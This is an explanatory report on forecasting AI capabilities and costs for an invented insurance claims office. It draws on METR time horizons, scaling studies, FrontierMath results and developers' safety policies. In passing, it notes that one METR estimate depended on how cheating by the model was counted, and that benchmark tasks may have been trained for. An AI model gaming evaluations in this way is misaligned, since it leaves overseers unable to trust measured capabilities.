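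A 60-minute coverage assessment does not equal a 60-minute task on METR's scale. METR times people who are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, while the office times assessors who know the policies well. METR also selects self-contained tasks that a program can grade. It found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, so the office can use METR's growth rate with some caution, but not its horizon.

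### Errors in the horizon estimates

METR has revised its tasks and its statistics. In January 2026 it increased its suite from 170 tasks to 228. Its estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake that METR corrected that March. Its software had penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and tended to raise those of weak ones. The true doubling times are therefore somewhat longer than the January estimates. The effect is modest, since a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling.

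The shortage of long tasks matters more. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had human times for just five of those. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite also had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 were. The post adds that the topics of these tasks were public, so developers could have trained for them, perhaps without intending to.

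With so few tasks, a handful of results can change an estimate a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours on the full suite but 7 hours and 11 minutes without the public tasks. Most of the difference came from a few machine learning tasks that the model did very well on.

Better results on easy tasks can also lower a model's estimated horizon because of the curve's shape. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve and stretching it to the right.

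Human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest tasks probably rank as longest partly because someone worked slowly or overestimated the time needed, and this inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR is very unsure of it.

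All these changes leave the estimate inside its published interval, which often runs from half the stated value to twice it. An error that large is one doubling either way, which in the example of the 8-hour target would shift the date by about three months at the fastest doubling time and by more than six months at the slowest. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* concludes that the data show a trend over several years but can't distinguish models released close together. Even GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months apart, have substantially overlapping intervals.

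### Forecasting from training compute

Developers can also forecast from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. During training, a model predicts the next token in a text, and its loss measures how poor those predictions are. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises. A developer can therefore train several small models, fit a curve to their losses, and predict the loss of a much larger model with good accuracy.

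Task success is harder to predict this way. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Small, steady gains in per-step accuracy can therefore appear as a sudden jump in task success, and a small error in predicting that accuracy produces a large error in the predicted success rate. Small models also tend to fail hard tasks completely, so there is no trend to extend.

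Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, most of it unrelated to the task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models on six hard reasoning benchmarks. The rank correlation between loss on ordinary web text and benchmark accuracy averaged only 0.36, where 1 would mean that loss ranked the models in the same order as accuracy. They cite Lourie and colleagues (2025), who found that only a minority of forecasts of task scores from compute extrapolate reliably.

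Patel and colleagues instead gave each model solutions written by stronger models and measured how well it predicted them, with extra weight on the most informative words. This raised the rank correlation to 0.81. It also roughly halved the error in forecasting a model's accuracy from early in training to a point with 18 times as much compute. The claims office has expert solutions in its old decision letters, but it would also need the model's probabilities for each word, which a supplier may not provide.

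*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) forecasts attainable scores instead of typical ones. Models with the same training compute can score very differently, because developers vary in how well they refine a model after its main training. The team therefore estimated, for each amount of compute, the score that 98% of models stay at or below. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of thousands of open models from one period and tested it on models from the next.

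On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models scoring under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On competition mathematics, newer models repeatedly scored above the curve. The curves missed their target by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so accounting for compute helped moderately. The main tests covered forecasts only about three months ahead, and only at amounts of compute for which the team already had data.

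An insurer that plans to run its own open model can use such a curve to estimate a rough upper limit on what a model of a given size can do on similar tasks. The curve is less useful to a buyer of closed models, because developers often don't publish how much compute they used for training.

The training compute needed for a given capability also falls over time, by about tenfold a year according to a guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. That seems to conflict with the results on the four stable benchmarks, where the ceiling on scores for a given amount of compute stayed much the same. The conflict may be partly because the team tested the stable curves on only nine months of later releases, and because the curves exclude the compute that developers use after the main training, where progress is especially hard to measure, according to the Epoch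 AI post. Until someone resolves this, an office shouldn't try to predict when a future capability will arrive from compute alone.

### What breaks a trend

In the example of the 8-hour target, changing only the trend's start date moved the forecast from 10 months to 21. One reason to choose a recent start date is that progress seems to have sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues, using different data, also found a change of speed in April of that year. But a short trend depends on very few models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first suggestion of a faster trend rested on six data points, and METR gives no margin of error for its 89-day figure.

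We can check these figures against the index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that about five index points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for the period since 2023. Naam's rule comes from METR's own horizons, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation, but it makes the middle figure a reasonable central estimate, with the other two as a range.

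A forecast that compromises between two trends can still be wrong. In January 2026, Cotra was unsure whether the faster trend was real and forecast that the best 50% horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who now works at METR, decided that the forecast had been much too low. But the interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to settle the question.

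The shape of the trend is also disputed. METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data are not enough to determine which shape is right. Shapes that look alike over the past two years can give very different forecasts for the end of the office's plan.

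**Saturation.** In May 2026, along with its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, METR added a warning that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how it counted cheating. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a tight budget. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A planner who extends the January doubling times through 2027 is therefore relying on a trend that METR finds increasingly hard to check.

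A new training method can push progress above the earlier trend, as happened with the reasoning models of late 2024, but the gain can run out. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that the fast growth since 2024 will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a large share of developers' compute and can no longer grow faster than total compute.

More recent evidence from one developer suggests the opposite. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic studying its internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but considers that share very uncertain. If Epoch AI's index sped up by the same factor, the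 office's six months would shrink to about three.

The office should not enter that figure yet. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, and the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. The result also depends on internal models that outsiders cannot buy. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate had not changed, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. The internal models may reach customers later, so the rate is worth rechecking every few months.

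**Supply limits.** A trend line doesn't account for limits on chips, electricity or money. Ho and colleagues warn that slower growth in training compute could slow the rise in capability, and Raffel's figures on training costs make it doubtful that spending can keep growing at its current rate for four years. According to Infobae, METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months but was not confident, having changed its view several times during the study. The office's plan runs almost three years past those 12 months.

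Naam compared the trends with AI performance on work unlike the benchmarks, using records of research tasks inside two developers. Systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the capability index were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extended trends implied.

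Part of this difference arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert can be as much as ten times faster. That still leaves a gap of three to four times. The slow growth is harder to interpret, because staff choose what to give the AI and may hand over harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. An insurer's records would have the same flaw if assessors could decide which claims the system drafts. The claims office avoids this by rerunning the same 120 files and drawing any new files at random from the claims log.

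## Forecasting from costly test runs and expert judgement

The curve through the claims office's three scores uses only the totals, so it treats the current model's 66 failures alike, even though the model may have come close on some of those files and have no chance on others. Testing each file more extensively can identify the near misses, which the next model is most likely to complete. The office can also ask people who may know things that past scores don't reflect, such as a supplier's plans.

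### Many attempts at the tasks a model fails

When small models all score zero on a task, there is no trend to extend. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, avoided this problem by letting each model try a task until it succeeded, up to about 100,000 times, and dividing successes by attempts. A model that succeeds once in 20,000 attempts then scores 0.005% instead of zero.

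They trained models of different sizes on the same data and fitted the curve

P = exp(−cN^(−α))

where P is the success rate, N is the model's number of parameters (the numbers it learns in training), and c and α describe the task. Using models of 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted that one with 2.4 billion would score 5.987% on a coding test. It scored 5.990%. That was the best of four predictions, and the worst, on a task of naming films from emoji, was 19% too high. The method assumes that success rates keep following the same curve. On five of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, improvement sped up as models grew, so the curve did not fit. The larger model also had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one used for the fit.

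An office cannot grade 100,000 drafts of one claim. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, predict success over many attempts from far fewer. They estimate how success rates vary across the tasks, and give most of the extra attempts to the tasks the model fails most often. Their predictions were more accurate than those from fitting a straight line to the early results. But they tested the predictions only against more attempts by the same model, so the study does not show that a success that is rare now will be common in the next model.

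In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on the easier tiers of its FrontierMath problems. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once. Across all the runs of all models that Epoch AI had on file, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Epoch AI reasoned that if a model can find the right ideas even once, a later model is more likely to find them reliably.

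Its results on Tier 4, the hardest set, let us check this against a later model. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that runs before GPT-5.2 Pro's test had solved 13 of the 48 problems.

| Earlier record of the problem | Problems | Solved by GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once by some model | 13 | 11 (85%) |
| Never solved | 35 | 4 (11%) |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-5.2, at another setting, was the first to solve at least one of the 13. But an earlier round gave a similar result. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, three expensive systems together solved all eight problems that models had solved before, but only one of the other 40.

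The forecast did not hold for long. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on the corrected Tier 4 in September 2026, so it must have solved many problems that no model had solved when GPT-5.2 Pro took the test. Models can also solve problems in ways nobody anticipated. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a newly solved problem where the model apparently found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

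Some problems had gone unsolved because they were faulty. In 2025 Epoch AI guessed that even with unlimited attempts, about 20% of the problems in the easier tiers would remain unsolved, after allowing for errors in 10%. It later found that errors were far more common. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected set, reaching about 87% for the leading models on the easier tiers. This suggests that the old answer key had been rejecting correct answers.

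### One success in 50 attempts, or none

Suppose the claims system passes one file once in 50 attempts and another file in none of 50. The estimated success rates are 2% and 0%, but the 95% interval for the first runs from about 0.05% to 11%, and the second rate could be as high as about 6%. If a file's true rate is 2%, the system has a 36% chance of failing all 50 attempts, so the difference in rates between any one pair of files like this could easily be luck.

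The single success is still useful because, unlike fifty failures, it proves that the documents are sufficient and that the grader can accept an answer.

More attempts narrow the range slowly. Epoch AI picked ten problems that no run had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each, and all of them failed. After 132 failures on a problem, the success rate is probably below about 2.3%, but the model could still be able to solve it. If a problem has ten steps and a model gets each right half the time, it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of one success. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would solve the problem about once in nine attempts.

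Epoch AI adds that this reasoning works only where guessing almost never succeeds. A coverage decision is often a choice between paying and refusing, so the office should count a draft as a success only if it reaches the right decision, cites the right clause and gives sound reasons.

### A preview of the claims office's next score

In the invented example, the office still has access to the older model, which completed 36 of its files and failed 84. To test whether repeated attempts predict a later model's results on these files, the office gives the older model ten more attempts at each file it failed, then checks how the current model did on the same files.

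| Older model's record (invented) | Files | Completed by the current model |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on the first run | 36 | 33 (92%) |
| Failed at first, then passed at least once in ten | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Failed every time | 64 | 8 (12.5%) |

The office then gives the current model ten more attempts at each of its own 66 failures. It passes 22 at least once and never passes the other 44. If the next model improves by as much as the last one did, the office can expect it to complete

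54 × 0.92 + 22 × 0.65 + 44 × 0.125 ≈ 69 files

or 58%. Allowing for chance, the result could be anywhere from about 59 to 80 files. The office needs 73 to reach its break-even rate of 60.5%.

Grading is the main expense. The two sets of runs together produce 1,500 drafts, which would take the senior assessors 375 hours to grade. The model judge could sort them first, but it wrongly passed 12 of 66 bad drafts when the office validated it. At that rate it would pass about 270 bad drafts here, which would far outnumber the rare good ones, so an assessor has to check every draft the judge passes. Checking the bad ones takes about 70 hours, and the good ones add to that.

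### Larger budgets, better tools and fine-tuning

Testing today's models with a larger token budget can also preview what later models will do, if those models do cheaply what today's do at great expense. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that, on a set of competition mathematics problems, a model that cost $0.10 to run on the test matched what a $1 model had achieved about three months earlier. On graduate-level science questions, however, scores under a fixed spending limit levelled off. The claims office's capability curve reached 60% with a large budget, so a later model might reach about 60% under the standard plan, though not necessarily within three months.

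Testing a current model with better tools previews later systems if developers go on to build those tools into their products. In Epoch AI's 2025 collection of FrontierMath runs, only ChatGPT Agent could search the web, and it solved 14 problems that nothing else had. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, an older survey, estimated that tools, prompts, harnesses and ways of choosing among several answers typically improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. If training budgets grow fivefold a year, as Raffel's source estimates, that improvement equals roughly one to two years of growth. However, Epoch AI did not check these estimates against later models, and the models it surveyed are long out of date.

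Results from well-equipped systems are also hard to compare over time. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for these systems, but acknowledges that their scores come from very different harnesses. The claims office can avoid this by giving every model the same improved set-up.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, noticed that a model too weak to beat guessing on a task often succeeds after fine-tuning, and that more examples let even weaker models succeed. They measured how capable a model had to be before it began to succeed, for different numbers of examples D, and fitted

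E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

E is the loss at which models begin to succeed. Reducing D to the few examples that fit in a prompt forecasts when models will succeed without fine-tuning.

The team made its forecasts using only models with 3 billion parameters, then checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted starting point was close to the real one. The team could forecast this point up to about four times ahead in training compute for general knowledge and school mathematics, but only about two times ahead for the other two tasks. With training compute growing fivefold a year, those leads are roughly ten and five months. The team could not check a fifth forecast, that Llama 2 models would begin to solve a harder set of coding problems at about 325 billion parameters.

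The method predicts when success begins but not how fast it then rises, so it adds little for a file type on which the office already scores 45%. It might suit the tasks on the office's impossibility list, but the office would need an open model, saved copies from several stages of its training, and people able to run many rounds of fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may be less informative about agents, which must combine many skills. The method from Patel and colleagues needs no fine-tuning, but it forecasts only within one model's training.

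Forecasts of model capabilities can fail when a new kind of model arrives. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used AI judges that read transcripts to predict the capabilities of models about half a year ahead. Judges that predated reasoning models underestimated them, because the relationship between a model's behaviour in a transcript and its capability had changed. The index trend that Ho and colleagues extended from September 2024 was only slightly too low over the same transition.

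### Treating falling prices as a forecast

If a system can already do a task at a price nobody would pay, the office can forecast the price instead of the capability. Where P is today's price and prices fall f-fold a year, the price after t years is

P / f^t

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and November 2025. If that rate continues, a successful run that costs $40 today would cost $4 to $8 in a year.

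That estimate follows the cheapest models at each level of performance. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead estimates how list prices per token changed across the whole market from January 2025 to July 2026, after adjusting for capability. The table applies each estimate to the $40 run and, for Zhu's, assumes that the number of tokens stays the same.

| Basis of the forecast | Price in a year | Interval |
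|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, science questions | $7.50 | $3.50 to $16 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | $3.40 | $1.50 to $7.60 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, software repair | $8.60 | $1.20 to $59 |
| Zhu, market price for a given capability | $24 | $16 to $36 |
| Zhu, price of the same model | $37 | Not given |

The software estimate rests on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. Zhu's last figure matters most to a buyer who stays with one model. Nearly all the savings came from new models that offered more for a similar price, so that buyer would miss most of them. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in two months, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

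The price per token can fall without lowering the price per completed task, because newer models may write more. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per task. The evidence for or against a decline is weak, because Zhu applied token counts from one set of measurements in mid-2026 to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman (2026) used to estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

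An office that always buys the newest model may see its costs rise. Gundlach and colleagues found that running whichever model held the record became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. On science questions, roughly half of the apparent progress was associated with higher spending. *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (Watkins, 2026) gives an example in which the price of a unit of AI work falls from a dollar to ten cents, but a job that took one unit now takes 50, so the bill rises from one dollar to five.

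For the claims office, whether a project pays can depend on which estimate of falling prices it uses. Suppose the higher token limit costs an extra £20 a claim, and a better model reaches 70% at that limit a year from now. The system would then save 10.8 minutes a claim, worth £10.80. If the extra charge fell fivefold to £4, the office would gain £6.80 a claim. If it fell by 40% to £12, the office would lose £1.20, and if it fell by only 7%, the loss would be nearly £8. The office should therefore ask its supplier about past price changes on its own plan before relying on a market average.

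### Asking people for forecasts

"Will AI be good at claims next year?" is a poor question because two people could disagree about the answer even after the year is over. A resolvable question specifies the test, the threshold and the date: "Six months from now, will a model on general sale complete at least 73 of our 120 files under the standard plan, as graded by the senior assessors?"

Forecasters should start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. The office's last two model upgrades added 14 and 18 files. Another step of that size would bring the total to between 68 and 72, just short of the target. A forecaster who expects 90 needs a reason to think the next step will be twice as large.

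The office should also ask for a range, such as one with a 10% chance that the total falls below it and a 10% chance that the total falls above it. If about eight in ten results fall inside a person's ranges, the ranges are about the right width. Everyone should write down an answer before the group discusses it, because otherwise people may just adopt the most senior person's guess.

The Brier score measures how good a set of probability forecasts was. For N questions, with forecast f and outcome o (1 if the event happened and 0 if not),

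Brier score = sum of (f − o)² / N

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Question about the next model (invented) | Outcome | Manager | Assessor | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes at least 60 files | Yes | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Completes at least 73 files | No | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| Completes at least 10 of 30 liability files | No | 50% | 10% | 30% |
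| Costs at least a fifth less | Yes | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.198** | **0.093** | **0.111** |

On the second question, for example, the manager's penalty is 0.7² = 0.49 and the assessor's is 0.2² = 0.04. The averaged forecasts score worse than the assessor but better than 0.145, the mean of the two people's scores. Averaging forecasts never scores worse than that mean, and the gain grows with the disagreement between forecasters. Four questions are far too few to show which forecaster to trust, and averaging is a sensible default until the office knows.

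### How well forecasters have done

Expert panels have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and practised forecasters, reported a median forecast of 14% for the best 2026 score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but a model reached 33%. The benchmark's problems change over time, so the forecast and the result may not refer to the same set. Epoch AI came closer with its October 2025 projection of 70% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. By June, the leading models scored about 87%, though on the corrected problems.

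Other forecasts have overestimated the pace of change. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, predicted faster progress than its team found when it later graded the predictions. A forecast that prices would keep falling tenfold a year would also have been too fast, judging by Zhu's figures for early 2026. Because forecasts have erred in both directions, the office has no good reason to add a fixed correction to every forecast, but it should ask for wide ranges.

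The office could also ask AI models for forecasts. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) had several models predict benchmark scores for 2026 and 2027. All of them predicted improvement, but by widely different amounts. The office should score a model's forecasts as it would an employee's before giving them any weight.

### Combining the methods

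| Method | How far ahead it is useful | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | About a year in backtests, with growing error after that | One run per model | Scores level off, or the pace changes |
| Many attempts | The next model or two | Expert grading | Files are faulty, or a new model works differently |
| Larger budget or better tools | Months, on some tasks | Tokens and set-up time | Extra spending does not help with the task |
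| Fine-tuning | Two to four times the training compute | An open model and specialist staff | The task combines many skills |
| Extending a price trend | About a year | Very little | Prices stall, or tasks need more tokens |
| Expert panel | Any date, but long forecasts take years to score | Staff time | Members share the same wrong assumption |

For the question about 73 files in six months, the office can combine three of these. Extending the trend gives a score almost exactly at the threshold, so the chance of reaching it is about 50%. Extrapolating from the repeated attempts gives 69 files, which implies a chance of about 30%. The staff's average forecast, in this invented example, is 45%. The office has no track record to justify different weights, so it takes the plain average of the three, about 42%.

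All three forecasts rely on the same 120 files and the same two past upgrades, so they are not independent. If the current model completed 54 partly by luck, all three are too high, and averaging them does not correct that.

The gap between 50% and 30% is also worth investigating. The repeated attempts give the lower figure because the current model never passed 44 of the files. That could mean that scores are about to level off, or that some of those files have missing pages. An assessor can check for missing pages in a few days, and the answer would improve the forecast more than changing the weights.

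The office has fewer sources to combine when it forecasts the later years of the plan. The repeated attempts predict the next model, not those on sale in month 45, and the main estimates in both price studies cover less than two years. That leaves the trend and people's judgement, and the forecast range should widen every year.

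## Writing the forecast into a plan

The claims office's combined forecast gave a 42% chance that, within six months, a model on general sale would complete 73 of the 120 files, just above the break-even rate of 60.5%. A plan that ends 45 months after the test also needs forecasts for later dates. In this invented example, the office extends its forecast as follows.

| Months after the test (invented) | Chance that a model on sale has crossed 60.5% |
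|---|---|
| 3 | 10% |
| 6 | 42% |
| 9 (planned launch) | 55% |
| 21 | 75% |
| 45 (end of the plan) | 85% |

The remaining 15% is the chance that no model crosses the threshold during the plan, mainly because the office can't rule out from its data that scores will level off at 60%. A launch fixed for month 9 would have little better than an even chance of success. The office therefore drops the fixed date and ties each step to a measured result.

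### Commitments and their triggers

The office lists its commitments by how much each would cost to undo. Its eight assessors handle 1,000 assessments a month. Each assessor costs £7,500 a month, or £1 a minute.

| Commitment (invented) | Cost of undoing it | Trigger | Decision today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the test files and fix the link to the claims software | Almost nothing | None | Do now |
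| Train reviewers and write checking procedures | Some staff time | 63 files | Prepare |
| Silent trial on live claims | £3,000 of grading | 73 files | Defer |
| Limited rollout | About a month's losses | 82 files, and a silent trial that agrees with the test | Defer |
| Cut permanent posts | Six months of rehiring and training | Six months of measured savings | Defer |

The trigger of 63 files leaves time for training and procedures, which take three months. If the capability index keeps rising by 14 points a year, the office's score should rise by about 2.7 percentage points a month at this level, or ten files in three months. The office therefore starts training and procedures ten files early. For now, it is only getting quotes and choosing who will run the training.

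With a score of 73, there is still almost an even chance that the model's true success rate is below break-even. Testing many models makes a lucky pass more likely. A model with a true rate of 55% has about a 12% chance of completing at least 73 files. If the office tested eight such models and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 63%. The real chance is lower because all the models work on the same files, but it is still far too high for a decision about jobs. That risk is acceptable for a silent trial, which costs little and uses new claims. At 82 files, the office can be about 95% confident that the true rate is above break-even.

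### Acting too early and acting too late

Using a system with a 45% success rate loses the office £17,700 a month. Failing to use one with a 70% success rate forgoes £10,800 a month. Suppose the office is unsure which of the two it has, but would know after waiting a month. If q is the chance that the system is good enough, E the cost of acting when it is not, and W the cost of waiting when it is, the office should act if

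q > E / (E + W)

| Step (invented) | E | W | Act if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | £3,000 | £10,800 | 22% |
| Use on all claims, with the option to stop after a month | £17,700 | £10,800 | 62% |
| Use on all claims after cutting staff, with six months needed to rehire | £106,200 | £10,800 | 91% |

The system is the same in all three rows, but the office needs stronger evidence when going back costs more. The threshold also depends on how quickly the office can learn whether the system is good enough. If that took six months, W would rise to £64,800 and the last threshold would fall to 62%. An office that can test a new model in a few days loses less by waiting for strong evidence before it changes its staffing.

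### The contract, two vacancies and a fallback

The supplier offers a three-year contract from month 9 at £1,000 a month, or £1,125 a month with a right to leave after the first year. The plain contract costs £36,000. The other costs £40,500 if the office stays and £13,500 if it leaves, so the break clause pays for itself if the chance of leaving is more than one in six. The chance that no model has crossed 60.5% by month 21 is 25%, so the office takes the clause. (The charge comes to £1 a claim, which raises the break-even rate by about one file in 120.)

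The office's right to leave the contract should be unconditional. If it depended on the test score, the office would be grading a test that could release it from the contract, and the supplier would have good reason to object.

Staffing involves much more money. Two of the eight assessors will retire in month 9. If the office leaves their posts empty, the other six will have 45,000 minutes a month for work that takes 60,000 without the system. With the current system, recorded staff time is 44.7 minutes a claim, so six people could just keep up. But the office would then have to use a system that loses £17,700 a month when the errors reviewers miss are included, and that loss wouldn't appear in the timesheets.

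The office could fill the two posts with permanent staff or with temporary staff for a year. Two temporary assessors would cost 20% more, or £36,000. Removing two permanent posts would cost six months' pay each, or £90,000 in total. Temporary staff are therefore cheaper on average if the chance that the office will no longer need the posts is above 40%. The office estimates that chance at 60%, based on a 75% chance that a model crosses the threshold by month 21 and an 80% chance that the rollout then goes well.

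That estimate holds only today. If month 9 arrives and no model has crossed, the chance of a crossing by month 21 is no longer 75% but

(75 − 55) / (100 − 55) = 44%

If we allow for a disappointing rollout, the chance that the office won't need the posts is about 36%, and permanent staff become slightly cheaper. The office should therefore make this decision when it has to start recruiting, using the latest test results, rather than when it writes the plan. An office with high staff turnover has little need for this calculation because it can hire permanently and later shrink by not replacing people who leave.

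If no better model has arrived by month 21, the office uses the break clause, fills the posts permanently and keeps running the test. It could still benefit from the best configuration it has already found, which scored 60% at an extra £20 a claim. If reviewers missed 5% of bad drafts instead of 10%, that configuration would save 10.2 minutes a claim, and the office would save money once the extra charge fell below about £9. That would take about six months from the date of the test if the price fell fivefold a year, and about a year and a half if it fell by 40% a year. If it fell by 7% a year, the charge would not get that low before the plan ended.

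### Keeping the test up to date

**When to rerun the evaluation.** Grading all 120 drafts takes 30 hours. Four companies released 44 major models in less than 11 months of 2026, so grading every one in full would occupy an assessor full time. The office can test only models it could buy that score clearly higher on the capability index, plus any model due to replace the one it uses. It also reruns the evaluation on its current configuration every three months, in case the provider has changed something. Anthropic says teams with tests in place can upgrade to a new model in days, while others face weeks of testing.

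When two successive models pass a file on all five runs, the office adds it to the regression suite and also keeps it among the 120. New files that no system can complete go into the capability suite. Descript, a video-editing company that Anthropic describes, also keeps its quality tests separate from its regression tests.

Once a year the office draws 120 new files and runs the same system on the old and new sets. If it scores 75% on the old set and 69% on the new one, the six-point difference comes from the files, so a forecaster should not treat it as a decline.

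The office also times its assessors again each year. If better software cut an unaided assessment from 60 minutes to 50, the break-even rate would rise from 60.5% to about 67%, and an office still using the old trigger could deploy a system that wastes time.

Evaluators need to record the model version, harness, effort setting, token limit, safeguards, access tier, price and date with every result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who refine a test to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results.

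The forecasts belong in the same log. If the best model completes only 66 files by month 6, the 42% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.42², or 0.18. One score means little, but after ten or so the office can start to weight its forecasting methods differently.

The log should also list temporary workarounds. In *The Two-Speed Roadmap*, Pan separates work that gains value as models improve, such as connections to private data, from work that loses it, such as software that compensates for a model's weakness. Pan asks whether the work will still be useful in six months. If not, the team should build it quickly, keep it easy to remove and write down when to delete it. For software that cuts long policies into extracts, the office might write: "Remove when a model does as well with the full policies as with extracts."

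### Who should own the test

The project manager should not own the test, because a low score could end the project. The supplier has an even clearer interest in a high score. The assessors have an interest in a low score, since a system that passes may replace some of them, but nobody else in the office knows enough to grade the drafts.

In the invented example, the insurer's audit team owns the files, the triggers and the log. Senior assessors still grade the work, but they see the system's drafts and their colleagues' work mixed together and unlabelled, so they can't easily favour either. Assessors from another branch regrade a sample. Anyone may propose a new trigger, but the audit team must record the change before the next run, so that nobody lowers the standard after seeing a score.

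Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets stricter rules for outside reviewers of the company's risk assessments. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. The policy also excludes teams whose income depends entirely on companies like Anthropic. But it guarantees such a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one, or if a report covers models above a very high capability threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision. The insurer's board can likewise launch a system that missed its trigger, as long as the board cannot change the recorded score.

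### How AI developers set their triggers

Leading developers publish safety policies describing the safeguards they will add as their models become more dangerous. They face the same lead-time problem as the office, because a developer that waits until a model crosses a danger threshold to start building safeguards has started too late.

Under its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic aimed for a fixed sixfold buffer between its current models and a danger threshold, measured in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and tested at least every three months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it also committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

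In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further progress would affect results. Its methods could not predict with confidence how far a model was from a threshold. Anthropic (2026) admits in its changelog that it finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic elicitation, and that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the buffer. It also changed the testing interval to a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. At the ninefold yearly growth that Anthropic uses as an illustration elsewhere in the policy, a fourfold increase takes less than eight months.

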